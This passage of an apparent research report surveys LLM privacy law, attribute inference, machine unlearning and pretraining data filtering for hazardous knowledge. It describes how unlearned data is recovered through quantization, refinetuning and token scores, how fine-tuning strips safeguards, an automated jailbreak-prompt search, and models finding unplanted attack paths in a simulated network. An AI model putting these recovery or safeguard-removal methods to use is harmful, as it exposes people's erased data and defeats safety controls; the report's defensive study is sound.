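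A small model with strong differential privacy could therefore plausibly pass. Developers probably cannot show today that a large chatbot trained on the open web passes for every person in its data. A model that fails is not illegal, but the GDPR applies to it, so the developer needs a legal basis, must inform people and must respect their rights, including the right to erasure, which is hard to apply to model weights.

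If a model isn't anonymous, the EDPB also expects other companies that use it to check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* points out that this would take considerable effort. Under Hamburg's approach, these companies wouldn't need to check the training.

A model can also stop counting as anonymous. If a new attack extracts personal data from a model that its developer had good reason to think anonymous, the CNIL may treat this as a data breach. The developer then has to notify the regulator within 72 hours if people are at risk. The developer won't necessarily be at fault, but in serious cases the CNIL may order it to retrain or withdraw the model.

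### Guessing facts the model never stored

A model can also reveal something about a person who does not appear in its training data. Robin Staab and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). In one example, someone complains online about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection on their commute. Drivers associate hook turns with Melbourne, and GPT-4 guessed that the writer lived there.

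Staab and colleagues collected the comments of 520 real Reddit users and had people label the users' attributes, such as location, age, sex, income and occupation. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for the same attributes. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that this cost about a hundredth as much as using human investigators. Removing obvious identifiers with commercial software did not prevent the models from inferring the attributes, because the clues were in ordinary remarks.

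The models probably weren't remembering these users, although Reddit comments are common in training data. A 2024 follow-up, *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, tested 18 models on more than 7,800 comments that language models had written in the voices of invented people. It reached the same conclusions as the tests on real comments, even though the models couldn't have memorized the home towns of people who don't exist.

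Models can also infer who someone is. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous profiles to other accounts of the same people. In their best result, they correctly matched 68% of the users, and nine in ten of the matches they made were right, whereas the best older method found almost none. This is a problem for the EU's plans to make more use of pseudonymization, at least when the data is free text, because replacing a name with a code gives little protection if a model can identify the writer from the rest of the text.

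Measures against memorization don't prevent a model from inferring personal information from text in its prompt. Deleting a woman's records from the training data, removing duplicates and training with differential privacy don't remove general facts from the model, such as where drivers make hook turns. The information about her comes from the comments that someone pastes into the prompt. A better model will generally also be better at this kind of inference, because it generalizes from what it has learned about how people write and live.

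The EDPB's test does not cover the harm either, because it concerns only people whose data the developer used for training. A model could pass the test and still infer the incomes of people outside the training data. The EDPB notes that developers often build models to make inferences about such people.

Under the GDPR, a company that infers its customers' incomes and records them is processing personal data and needs a legal basis. The EDPB accepts that statistically inferred details can be personal data even if they are wrong. The GDPR offers much less protection against a stalker who pastes an ex-partner's posts into a chatbot, because it exempts purely personal activities. Regulators could ask chatbot providers to make their systems refuse such requests, but Staab and colleagues found that safety training did not stop the models they tested from answering.

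### The case for regulating outputs

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group, Stout (2026) argues that regulators should stop asking what is in a model's weights. Stout claims that memorization is rare and that developers can reduce it further by removing duplicates from the training data and filtering outputs. A plausible statement about someone is often a guess, Stout adds, so it doesn't prove that the model stored anything. In Stout's view, harm occurs only when an output discloses something, so the law should apply at that point.

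The second claim is right, and the wrong date of birth in noyb's complaint may be an example. Stout thinks that such errors are more like defamation than a data leak, and that treating every guess as a leak would push developers to remove useful abilities.

The figures behind the first claim are weaker. Stout cites the 604 extractions from GPT-2 as a rate of about 0.1% of 600,000 outputs. Carlini had complained about this misreading a year earlier, because his team checked only some of the outputs and about a third of those were memorized. Stout also cites recent tests by developers in which models completed about 1–4% of sampled passages word for word, but acknowledges that these tests use ordinary text and don't directly show whether a model will output sensitive personal information.

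Stout also reasons that memorization is concentrated in repeated and predictable text, including addresses and phone numbers. If so, personal data would be among the text most at risk, and a low average across all text would not show that risk. But phone numbers aren't predictable. The words "contact me at" are easy to guess, but the ten digits that follow carry about 33 bits of information, and a model can output the right ones only if it has learned them or found them in the prompt. Stout's claim that people with many pages about them, such as academics and journalists, are more exposed than private individuals is better supported, though the GPT-2 study found exceptions and fine-tuning on private records reverses the pattern.

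The third claim describes US federal law well. Each federal privacy statute covers particular businesses, such as health care providers, credit bureaus, banks or video services, and penalizes particular uses or disclosures. None treats weights as a record about a person. Stout adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair business practices, would have to show a substantial injury to consumers, and that weights alone cause none. But the claim doesn't describe European law, which already requires a legal basis for storing personal data, so in Europe Stout's view is an argument for changing the law.

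It doesn't quite fit California either. Stout writes that the state's privacy act doesn't expressly treat weights as personal information, but never mentions the 2024 amendment on AI systems that can output such information. The statement is literally correct because the amendment refers to systems, not weights. The amendment also leaves open how far a regulator could go, because the act still excludes much lawfully public information, which is common in web text. A phone number from a leaked customer file would be a much clearer case of personal information under the act than one from a university's staff page.

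Security is the best reason to apply rules before a model outputs personal data. If someone steals or downloads a hospital's model, the hospital no longer controls the prompts and may never learn what the model reveals. A rule that applied only at disclosure would come too late for those patients, but a duty to test the model before releasing it could protect them. When a model infers facts about a person that it hasn't memorized, Stout's focus on use is more helpful than any test of the weights, because the harm begins when someone asks the question.

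## Can a trained model be made to forget something?

People can ask a developer to erase or correct personal data in a model, but neither is easy because the weights hold no separate record of each person. The developer can remove documents completely by training a new model without them, but this usually costs too much to do for a single request. Cheaper techniques, known as unlearning, change the weights of the existing model. They often stop the model from outputting the target text, but researchers were still recovering such text in 2026.

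### Who asks for what

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, with exceptions for purposes such as research and the public interest. Article 16 lets them demand a correction. Companies normally have a month to comply, while California's privacy act allows 45 days, or 90 with an extension. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that computer scientists often assume Article 17 covers trained models as well as training data, although lawyers still dispute this. Bogen and colleagues think deleting a whole model at one person's request would be extreme, since thousands of other people's data also went into it.

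US regulators have ordered companies to delete whole models built with unlawfully obtained data. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from illegally collected Facebook data. The photo app Everalbum had used its customers' photos to build face recognition software for businesses, as JOLT Digest explains. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC went further than the Cambridge Analytica order and covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" unlawfully obtained data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Everalbum had ninety days to destroy them.

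An order like this avoids the technical problem because nobody has to work out what the model learned from whom. It suits a face recognition model built on one company's photos. But under the words "in whole or in part", a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens could have to be deleted because of one unlawful source.

The FTC seems to be moving away from deletion as a remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". He said so on the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given its users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion. Clarifai then deleted the 3 million photos anyway, along with the face recognition models it had trained on them, according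 to *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (Reuters, 2026). Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

Copyright holders want a model that keeps everything except their work. GEMA has already won an order that OpenAI stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs in the model itself.

### Removing one person

Suppose a vet named Marta Lind asks a developer to remove her from its model. She is invented, but her situation is ordinary. Four documents in the training data contain facts about her:

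- her clinic's staff page, with her name and phone number
- a newspaper profile, with her name, job and town
- her mother's obituary, which names Marta and says where she lives
- a council planning notice, which gives the home address of "M. Lind"

A search for her full name finds the first three and misses the planning notice. The obituary is mainly about her mother and also names a brother, who hasn't made a request. The developer has to decide whether the obituary counts as Marta's data. Bogen and colleagues similarly ask whether a request should cover family photographs or ones where the person is in the background.

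Suppose the developer deletes the staff page and the profile, keeps the obituary, and trains a new model from scratch. The two deleted documents have no influence on the new model, but it may still connect Marta with her town, and the address with "M. Lind". Even if the developer deletes all four documents, a user who pastes in some of Marta's forum posts may get a good guess at her job and town, just as GPT-4 guessed Melbourne from a remark about a hook turn.

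It is even harder to make a model forget famous people. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, ask what it would mean for a model to forget a former US president. They expect people to use the right to be forgotten mostly for facts that appear in few documents, and think developers can be optimistic about those cases. Their optimism seems justified about the effect on the rest of the model, but someone still has to find the data, as with Marta's four documents.

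A request to remove a song or a book raises the same difficulty. The rightsholder supplies a title, but unlearning software needs text to work on, so somebody has to choose which lyrics pages, quotations and summaries to include. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) tests ways of making that choice on a collection of about 5,000 books and songs. It measures whether a model that unlearns the chosen text stops reproducing the works and still performs well on everything else.

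### Retraining all or part of a model

Retraining from scratch guarantees that the deleted documents did not affect the new weights, but the new model's outputs may still look the same. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can draw a recognizable Mickey.

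Developers train new models regularly, so a document they delete from their training data today should not influence a later model unless they build that model on the old weights. For many requests, the practical question is therefore how long the person has to wait.

In 2021 a team led by Lucas Bourtoule proposed a way to remove data from a model with less retraining. The developer splits the training data into parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. To remove a document, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. This guarantees removal as strongly as full retraining does, because the other models were never trained on the document.

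With 20 shards, removing one document costs about a twentieth of a full retraining. The saving shrinks as requests arrive. If k documents are scattered at random over S shards, the share of the system that the developer must retrain is on average:

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

With 20 shards, removing Marta's four documents would mean retraining on about 19% of the shards on average. Removing 60 documents would mean retraining on about 95%, so the developer would save little compared with retraining from scratch.

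Sharding also works poorly for chatbots. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the developer has to run all 20 models to answer one question. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer must choose such a design before training, so nobody can apply it to an existing model like Llama 3 405B.

A third group of methods changes the existing weights and comes with a proof that the result is statistically close to a retrained model. The guarantee resembles differential privacy, with ε and δ limiting how far the two models can differ. But researchers developed nearly all of these methods for simpler models, such as image classifiers, and the methods don't transfer easily to large language models.

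### Pushing a model away from a text

Most unlearning of language models uses methods with no guarantee. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. It lowers p(x), the probability that the model gives to a text x, for every text in the "forget set", the material to remove:

ordinary training: minimize −log p(x)

gradient ascent: minimize log p(x)

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent never reaches a point where it is finished. If it runs for too long, it damages abilities that have nothing to do with the target. Developers therefore often add ordinary training on a "retain set", texts that the model should still handle well:

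minimize log p(forget text) − λ × log p(retain text)

The number λ sets how much weight the second goal gets.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade as it succeeds. It compares the probability that the model now gives the text with the probability it gave before unlearning:

r = p_new(x) ÷ p_old(x)

minimize (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

β controls how quickly the push fades. Its strength relative to gradient ascent is 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it falls to 0.18 by the time the text is ten billion times less likely than at the start.

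Other methods subtract what a model learned. A developer can train a copy of the model on the target until it memorizes it, then move the original weights in the opposite direction. *Who's Harry Potter*, a 2023 method, does a similar subtraction on the token probabilities while the model is writing. A developer can also train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the target. All of these methods take very little compute compared with retraining, but none guarantees that the information is gone.

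### What the benchmarks found

A good test of unlearning targets information that the model could have learned from only one source. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on them. They then used each unlearning method to try to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To see how far any damage spread, they asked the models about the removed authors, the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general. They compared the resulting models with one that had never been trained on the removed authors.

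A model can hide an answer without losing it, so they also calculated a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth, whatever it outputs. None of the four methods tested worked well, and it was difficult to remove knowledge of some authors without harming performance on the others.

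In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on real text. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on the Harry Potter books and pages from a fan site, then tried to remove only the books. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the model's output matches the correct text.

| Model | Continues passages from the books | Answers questions about the books | Answers questions about the fan site |
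|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, plus ordinary training on the fan site | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, plus a penalty for changing its fan-site predictions | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| *Who's Harry Potter* | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

The target is the score in the second row rather than zero, because a model that never saw the books can still score some points by guessing and by drawing on the fan site, which describes the same world. Gradient ascent made the model forget the books only by making it useless. NPO with the penalty came close to the retrained model on the books but lost a third of its score on the fan site.

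*Who's Harry Potter* looks like the best compromise, although its model answered questions about the books almost as well as it did before unlearning. A novelist might accept that, since copyright doesn't protect facts about a plot, but Marta Lind would not, because she wants the facts themselves removed.

Unlearning can also reveal that the target was in the training data. Most methods left the target either too predictable or too improbable, and a membership test can detect both. On a separate set of BBC articles, only plain gradient ascent came close to hiding that the articles had been in the training data, and the resulting model could no longer answer any questions.

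Quality fell further when Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, roughly the length of thirty novels. It also fell when they made four smaller deletion requests in a row, which is closer to what a company would face under the GDPR.

Both benchmarks are probably easier than real requests, because the researchers had just fine-tuned the models on the text to be removed and knew exactly what it was. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 real famous people as targets and gives the unlearning method no access to the documents from which the model learned about them.

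### How forgotten text comes back

People who download models often round the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This rounding, called quantization, can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.5231 to 0.5198. Rounded to the nearest tenth, both become 0.5 and the change is lost. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities deliberately make small changes, so rounding wipes out many of them.

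*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the main study of this effect, by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (cited in the 2026 survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*), found that models unlearned in this careful way kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the weights were rounded to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values for each weight, that average rose to 83%.

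Further training can bring the target back too. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) took Llama 2 models that had unlearned some of the invented authors and trained them on those authors again. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training recovered the material rapidly. Some recovery is unsurprising when the training data contains the answers, so the useful comparison is with a model retrained without those authors. The paper's new method resisted relearning better than the older ones, but not as well as retraining did.

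*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tended to output the forgotten content again after being fine-tuned on harmless text that did not include it. The study attributes much of this to syntax, since text with similar sentence structure can revive the target even if it is about something else. A company could therefore restore someone's details while adapting a model for an unrelated purpose.

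Researchers can sometimes recover supposedly forgotten information without changing the model's weights. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had apparently unlearned people's postcodes. It answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting. The researchers still recovered 97% of them by reading the scores the model gave each possible next token and considering only tokens that could be part of a postcode. Knowing the format of a postcode isn't enough to identify a particular person's, so the model must still have held nearly all the postcodes.

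These results matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can round its weights, train it further or read its token scores. Users of a commercial chatbot normally can't round its weights or read its token scores, but some companies sell fine-tuning. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning made chatbots recite books they had refused to recite.

### Three aims that people confuse

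Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the trouble comes from using "unlearning" to mean different things. A developer can delete a document from its dataset, which doesn't change existing models. It can remove the document's influence from a model, which in practice means retraining. It can also suppress certain outputs by adjusting the weights or adding a filter around the model. Most methods described as unlearning for language models only suppress outputs, even though they change the weights.

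Each aim answers a different complaint:

| Complaint | What would resolve it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had no right to train on someone's data | Deleting the data and retraining | Blocking answers about that person |
| The chatbot gives out a phone number | Reliably blocking the number | Deleting one of several pages that list it |
| The weights contain a song | A model from which nobody can extract it | A filter on the finished answers |
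| The chatbot invents a crime | Preventing the false answer | Deleting documents, since none tells that story |

Lawmakers and courts don't always ask for the strongest form of forgetting. In a 2019 ruling on people's requests that Google remove search results about them, the EU's highest court required Google to keep the links out of its European search results, but not to erase the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues see output suppression as the nearest equivalent for chatbots. The comparison helps developers somewhat less than it seems to, because developers control their models' weights, while Google did not control the pages it linked to.

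Copyright brings extra problems. A method that makes a model forget Spider-Man doesn't distinguish an infringing poster from a parody. To block pictures of Spider-Man reliably, a company also needs software that recognizes him, so the information stays somewhere in its system.

A developer might also defend itself by training a model without the plaintiff's novel, showing that the outputs are just as similar to the novel, and concluding that the novel didn't cause the similarity. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or adaptations of the novel may remain in the data. They are also wary of a plaintiff arguing that the novel did cause the similarity because the retrained model's outputs are less similar, since two models trained on identical data can give different outputs. Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual scores deal with that randomness by averaging over hundreds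 of models, but nobody could afford to do this for a large chatbot.

They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts and not to expect perfect removal, since they doubt that the technology will improve much soon. The experiments of 2026 support that doubt so far. The weakness of this advice is that somebody has to define a reasonable test. A regulator who read only the postcode model's answers would have concluded that it had forgotten everything. For a model that anyone can download, a reasonable test would at least include rounding the weights, doing some ordinary fine-tuning and checking the token scores. Safety researchers who want models to lose dangerous knowledge need the same kind of tests.

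### The noyb complaints

Two complaints by noyb concern false statements, where the gap between what the law requires and what the methods can do is widest. The first, from April 2024, is the one about a public figure's date of birth. Fortune (2024) attributes it to Max Schrems, the group's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, but said it could block answers to prompts that contained the man's name. That would also block everything else about him. OpenAI also failed to tell him what data it held about him or where the data came from, which the GDPR gives people a right to know.

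The second, more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, who asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that the answer described him as convicted of murdering two of his sons and sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer also included details that resembled his real life. In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle. The group wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to stop producing inaccurate results.

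Unlearning is a poor fit for either case. If no document says that Holmen killed anyone, the developer has nothing to put in a forget set. Retraining without the true documents about him might make things worse, since a model with less information about a person can invent the missing details. VaultGemma made more false statements than an ordinary model for much the same reason. Correcting a birth date means adding a fact, which a developer can do by fine-tuning the model or by putting the right date into its input.

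OpenAI's product changed in this second way. Dawn (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. Noyb replied that the false information was still in the system. Outsiders can't easily check this. The old model may still be likely to generate the story when web search is off, but it could do so without having stored it. That model may also no longer be in use.

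Neither complaint has produced a decision. The Austrian authority tried to settle the first one, then concluded in September 2024 that it did not have sole authority to decide the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI because the company's main EU office is in Ireland, passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending late that year. The Norwegian complaint has also gone to Ireland, and noyb listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing.

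The Irish regulator may first have to decide whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test Holmen has a strong case, because the answer used his full name and nothing marked it as a story. The right to correction would then apply to a sentence the model made up, and OpenAI would have to show that it can prevent that sentence, whether or not anything in the weights corresponds to it.

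## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model?

Data filtering leaves dangerous texts out of the training data, so the developer has nothing to remove from the finished model. This is possible because the developer knows in advance that it doesn't want its model to help anyone make a weapon. It usually isn't possible when someone asks to be forgotten, because the request arrives after training.

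Filtering is based on the assumption that dangerous knowledge is like an obscure chemist's date of birth, which a model can't state unless it saw one of the few documents that contain it. The opposing view is that a capable model can rebuild missing knowledge from harmless material, much as the small models in Song and Ye's experiment learned division without seeing every problem.

Dangerous knowledge includes both memorized facts and general skills. Nobody can deduce which genetic changes one laboratory saw in a virus, but working out why an experiment failed is a general skill. Experiments so far suggest that filtering training data works fairly well for specialized biology, at least in small models, but protects much less against hacking.

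### Testing for dangerous knowledge

A public test of dangerous knowledge can't contain that knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore had experts write questions about closely related material, such as earlier stages of the same research or single components of an attack. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Researchers still use a slightly smaller version, which has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

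The team removed questions that experts considered too sensitive to publish, and kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, which is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones. A low score suggests that a model lacks the facts it would need to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

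Li and colleagues also published an unlearning method, called CUT (a later version is known as RMU). While a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers prompt the model to act as a novice in a topic such as bioterrorism, then as an expert, and subtract the expert's activations from the novice's. The difference, h, is a direction that leads away from expertise. Further training then changes the weights to minimize:

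‖A_new(hazardous text) − (A_old(hazardous text) + c × h)‖² + α × ‖A_new(ordinary text) − A_old(ordinary text)‖²

A_old and A_new are the activations before and after unlearning, c sets how far unlearning pushes the activations towards the novice, and α sets how strongly it protects everything else. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge |
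|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Zephyr lost little general knowledge on average, but it did much worse on the neighbouring subjects of introductory virology and computer security. Its drop on the hazardous questions may also reflect more than lost knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that had only lost its knowledge could still use tricks like that, so a score of 29% suggests that CUT also disrupts how the model handles anything that looks like hazardous biology.

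That disruption withstood attacks through the prompt. An automated search for a prompt that would make Yi 34B answer succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, Li and colleagues designed the method for models that a company runs itself, where the company can apply unlearning again after a customer's fine-tuning. It can't do that to a downloaded copy. O'Brien and colleagues cite nine studies in which several hundred steps or fewer of further training undid safeguards added to finished models.

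### Filtering biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether knowledge that a model never learned is harder to restore. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They filtered the training data in two steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology papers related to the WMDP questions. Software checked every training document against the list and flagged those with at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents passed without further checks.
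2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. For a third, they used the classifier only on the last 50 billion tokens, where it judged about 47% of the flagged documents harmless. If the classifier is right, a keyword list alone deletes nearly as many harmless documents as hazardous ones.

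To keep the models from guessing the answers on WMDP, the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not drop noticeably.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but it soon undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. This is what one would expect if circuit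 breaking only hides the knowledge and the filtered models never learned it.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about one eighteen-hundredth as much text as the original training. They argue that the real obstacle is getting suitable text, because WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates an attacker's costs, since it includes expert-written questions, whereas the attack used published papers. Genuinely dangerous material may be harder to collect than these papers, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

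Filtering removed facts from the models but left them able to read, so they could still use information in the prompt. The researchers tested this by writing questions based on 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Only an expert could answer the questions without the abstract, but anyone could answer them with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using it, but none of the combinations of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the relevant information.

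This matters because many AI systems now search the web while they answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can give a model a search tool could also run the search themselves. That is true for a person who can follow the papers the search finds, but someone who can't may get a lot of help from a model that explains them.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping to make real facts harder to learn. It didn't help, and in many cases the filtered models then scored higher on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the fake papers had taught them how such questions are worded.

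### Anthropic's smaller effect

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on filtering out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one of each pair on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, and tested both on WMDP.

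Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the margin above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Both descriptions are correct, but the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. On 100 questions, it got about nine more right than random guessing would, and the filtered model got about six more. Scores on the harmless tests didn't fall significantly at that threshold. With stricter filtering, scores on harmless chemistry and biology fell first.

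In trials on invented documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers used it as a second check on documents that a smaller model had flagged. The resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect the filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the invented documents. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, so the evidence that filtering is durable still comes mainly from *Deep Ignorance*.

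### Removing parts of documents, or parts of the model

Deleting whole documents from the training data can discard a harmless textbook because of one hazardous paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead filters individual tokens, so the rest of the document can stay. Its review of earlier work also reports that models trained on less material about a harmful subject were sometimes harder to train to refuse requests about it.

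*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine hazardous knowledge to known weights. The developer sets aside some of the model's weights for the target subject and trains the model so that text on that subject changes mainly those weights. After training, the developer can delete them. In one test the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model kept more of its other knowledge than one trained on filtered data that was equally weak in biology.

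The main advantage of confining hazardous knowledge to dedicated weights is that the method tolerates labelling mistakes. When an ordinary filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it directly. With dedicated weights, less of that knowledge leaked into the rest of the model, and the leakage shrank as the models grew. However, the experiments used small models, and it is easier to specify the removal of all biology than of only its dangerous parts. If the method works at scale, one training run could in principle give a developer both a full model for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else.

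In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter medical text out of the training data and, during training, repeatedly push the model away from such text with gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. To make a model with one billion weights predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker would need over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. Across model sizes, the models also lost less general ability for the same amount of protection. Gradient ascent left a finished model useless in the *MUSE* tests, so it seems to work better while the model is still learning everything else.

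### Can a model work out what was left out?

None of these methods helps if the model can infer the missing knowledge. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can do this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about an unnamed place, "City 50337". Each statement gave only the approximate distance or direction between it and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away.

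Together, the distances identify the hidden city. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around a known city. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which is right. City 50337, for example, was Paris. Across five hidden cities, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time when asked directly. They could also often choose the typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

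GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the hints in the prompt and did not let it reason in writing. The successful models had therefore combined the hints during training, where nobody can watch the reasoning. Other models learned arithmetic rules from examples and could then write them as computer code, even a rule as arbitrary as adding 883. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them.

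The experiment shows that removing every explicit statement of a fact doesn't always remove the fact. It is weaker evidence about weapons. The model had about 5,000 hints for each city, all labelled with the same code name, whereas hints about a pathogen would be scattered through papers on other subjects. The model also already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to recognize it, while a filtered model would have no description of the missing technique to match the hints against. The arithmetic tasks come closer to inventing something, but their rules were very simple. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous this way.

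*Deep Ignorance* provides a more direct test, because its filtered models were still trained on a large amount of ordinary text. They didn't reconstruct the missing facts well enough to beat chance on the harder version of the questions. But the models were small and hadn't been trained to reason at length, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than problem solving, so the result is only weak evidence about a leading model of 2026. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of model size as future work.

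Filters also miss copies of a fact, so some apparent reconstruction is memorization. Early language models sometimes showed knowledge that their developers thought the training data lacked, according to *Shaping capabilities*, and unwanted text often turns up inside otherwise harmless documents. Researchers have to rule out a missed copy before concluding that a filtered model inferred a fact.

### Why cybersecurity is different

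The strongest evidence that filtering won't work everywhere comes from hacking. In December 2026, AISI reported how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and no one had intentionally planted a way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

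| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says that the two models found attack paths it had not placed in the network. Neither model can have recalled the route from memory, because the network's builders didn't know of one. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

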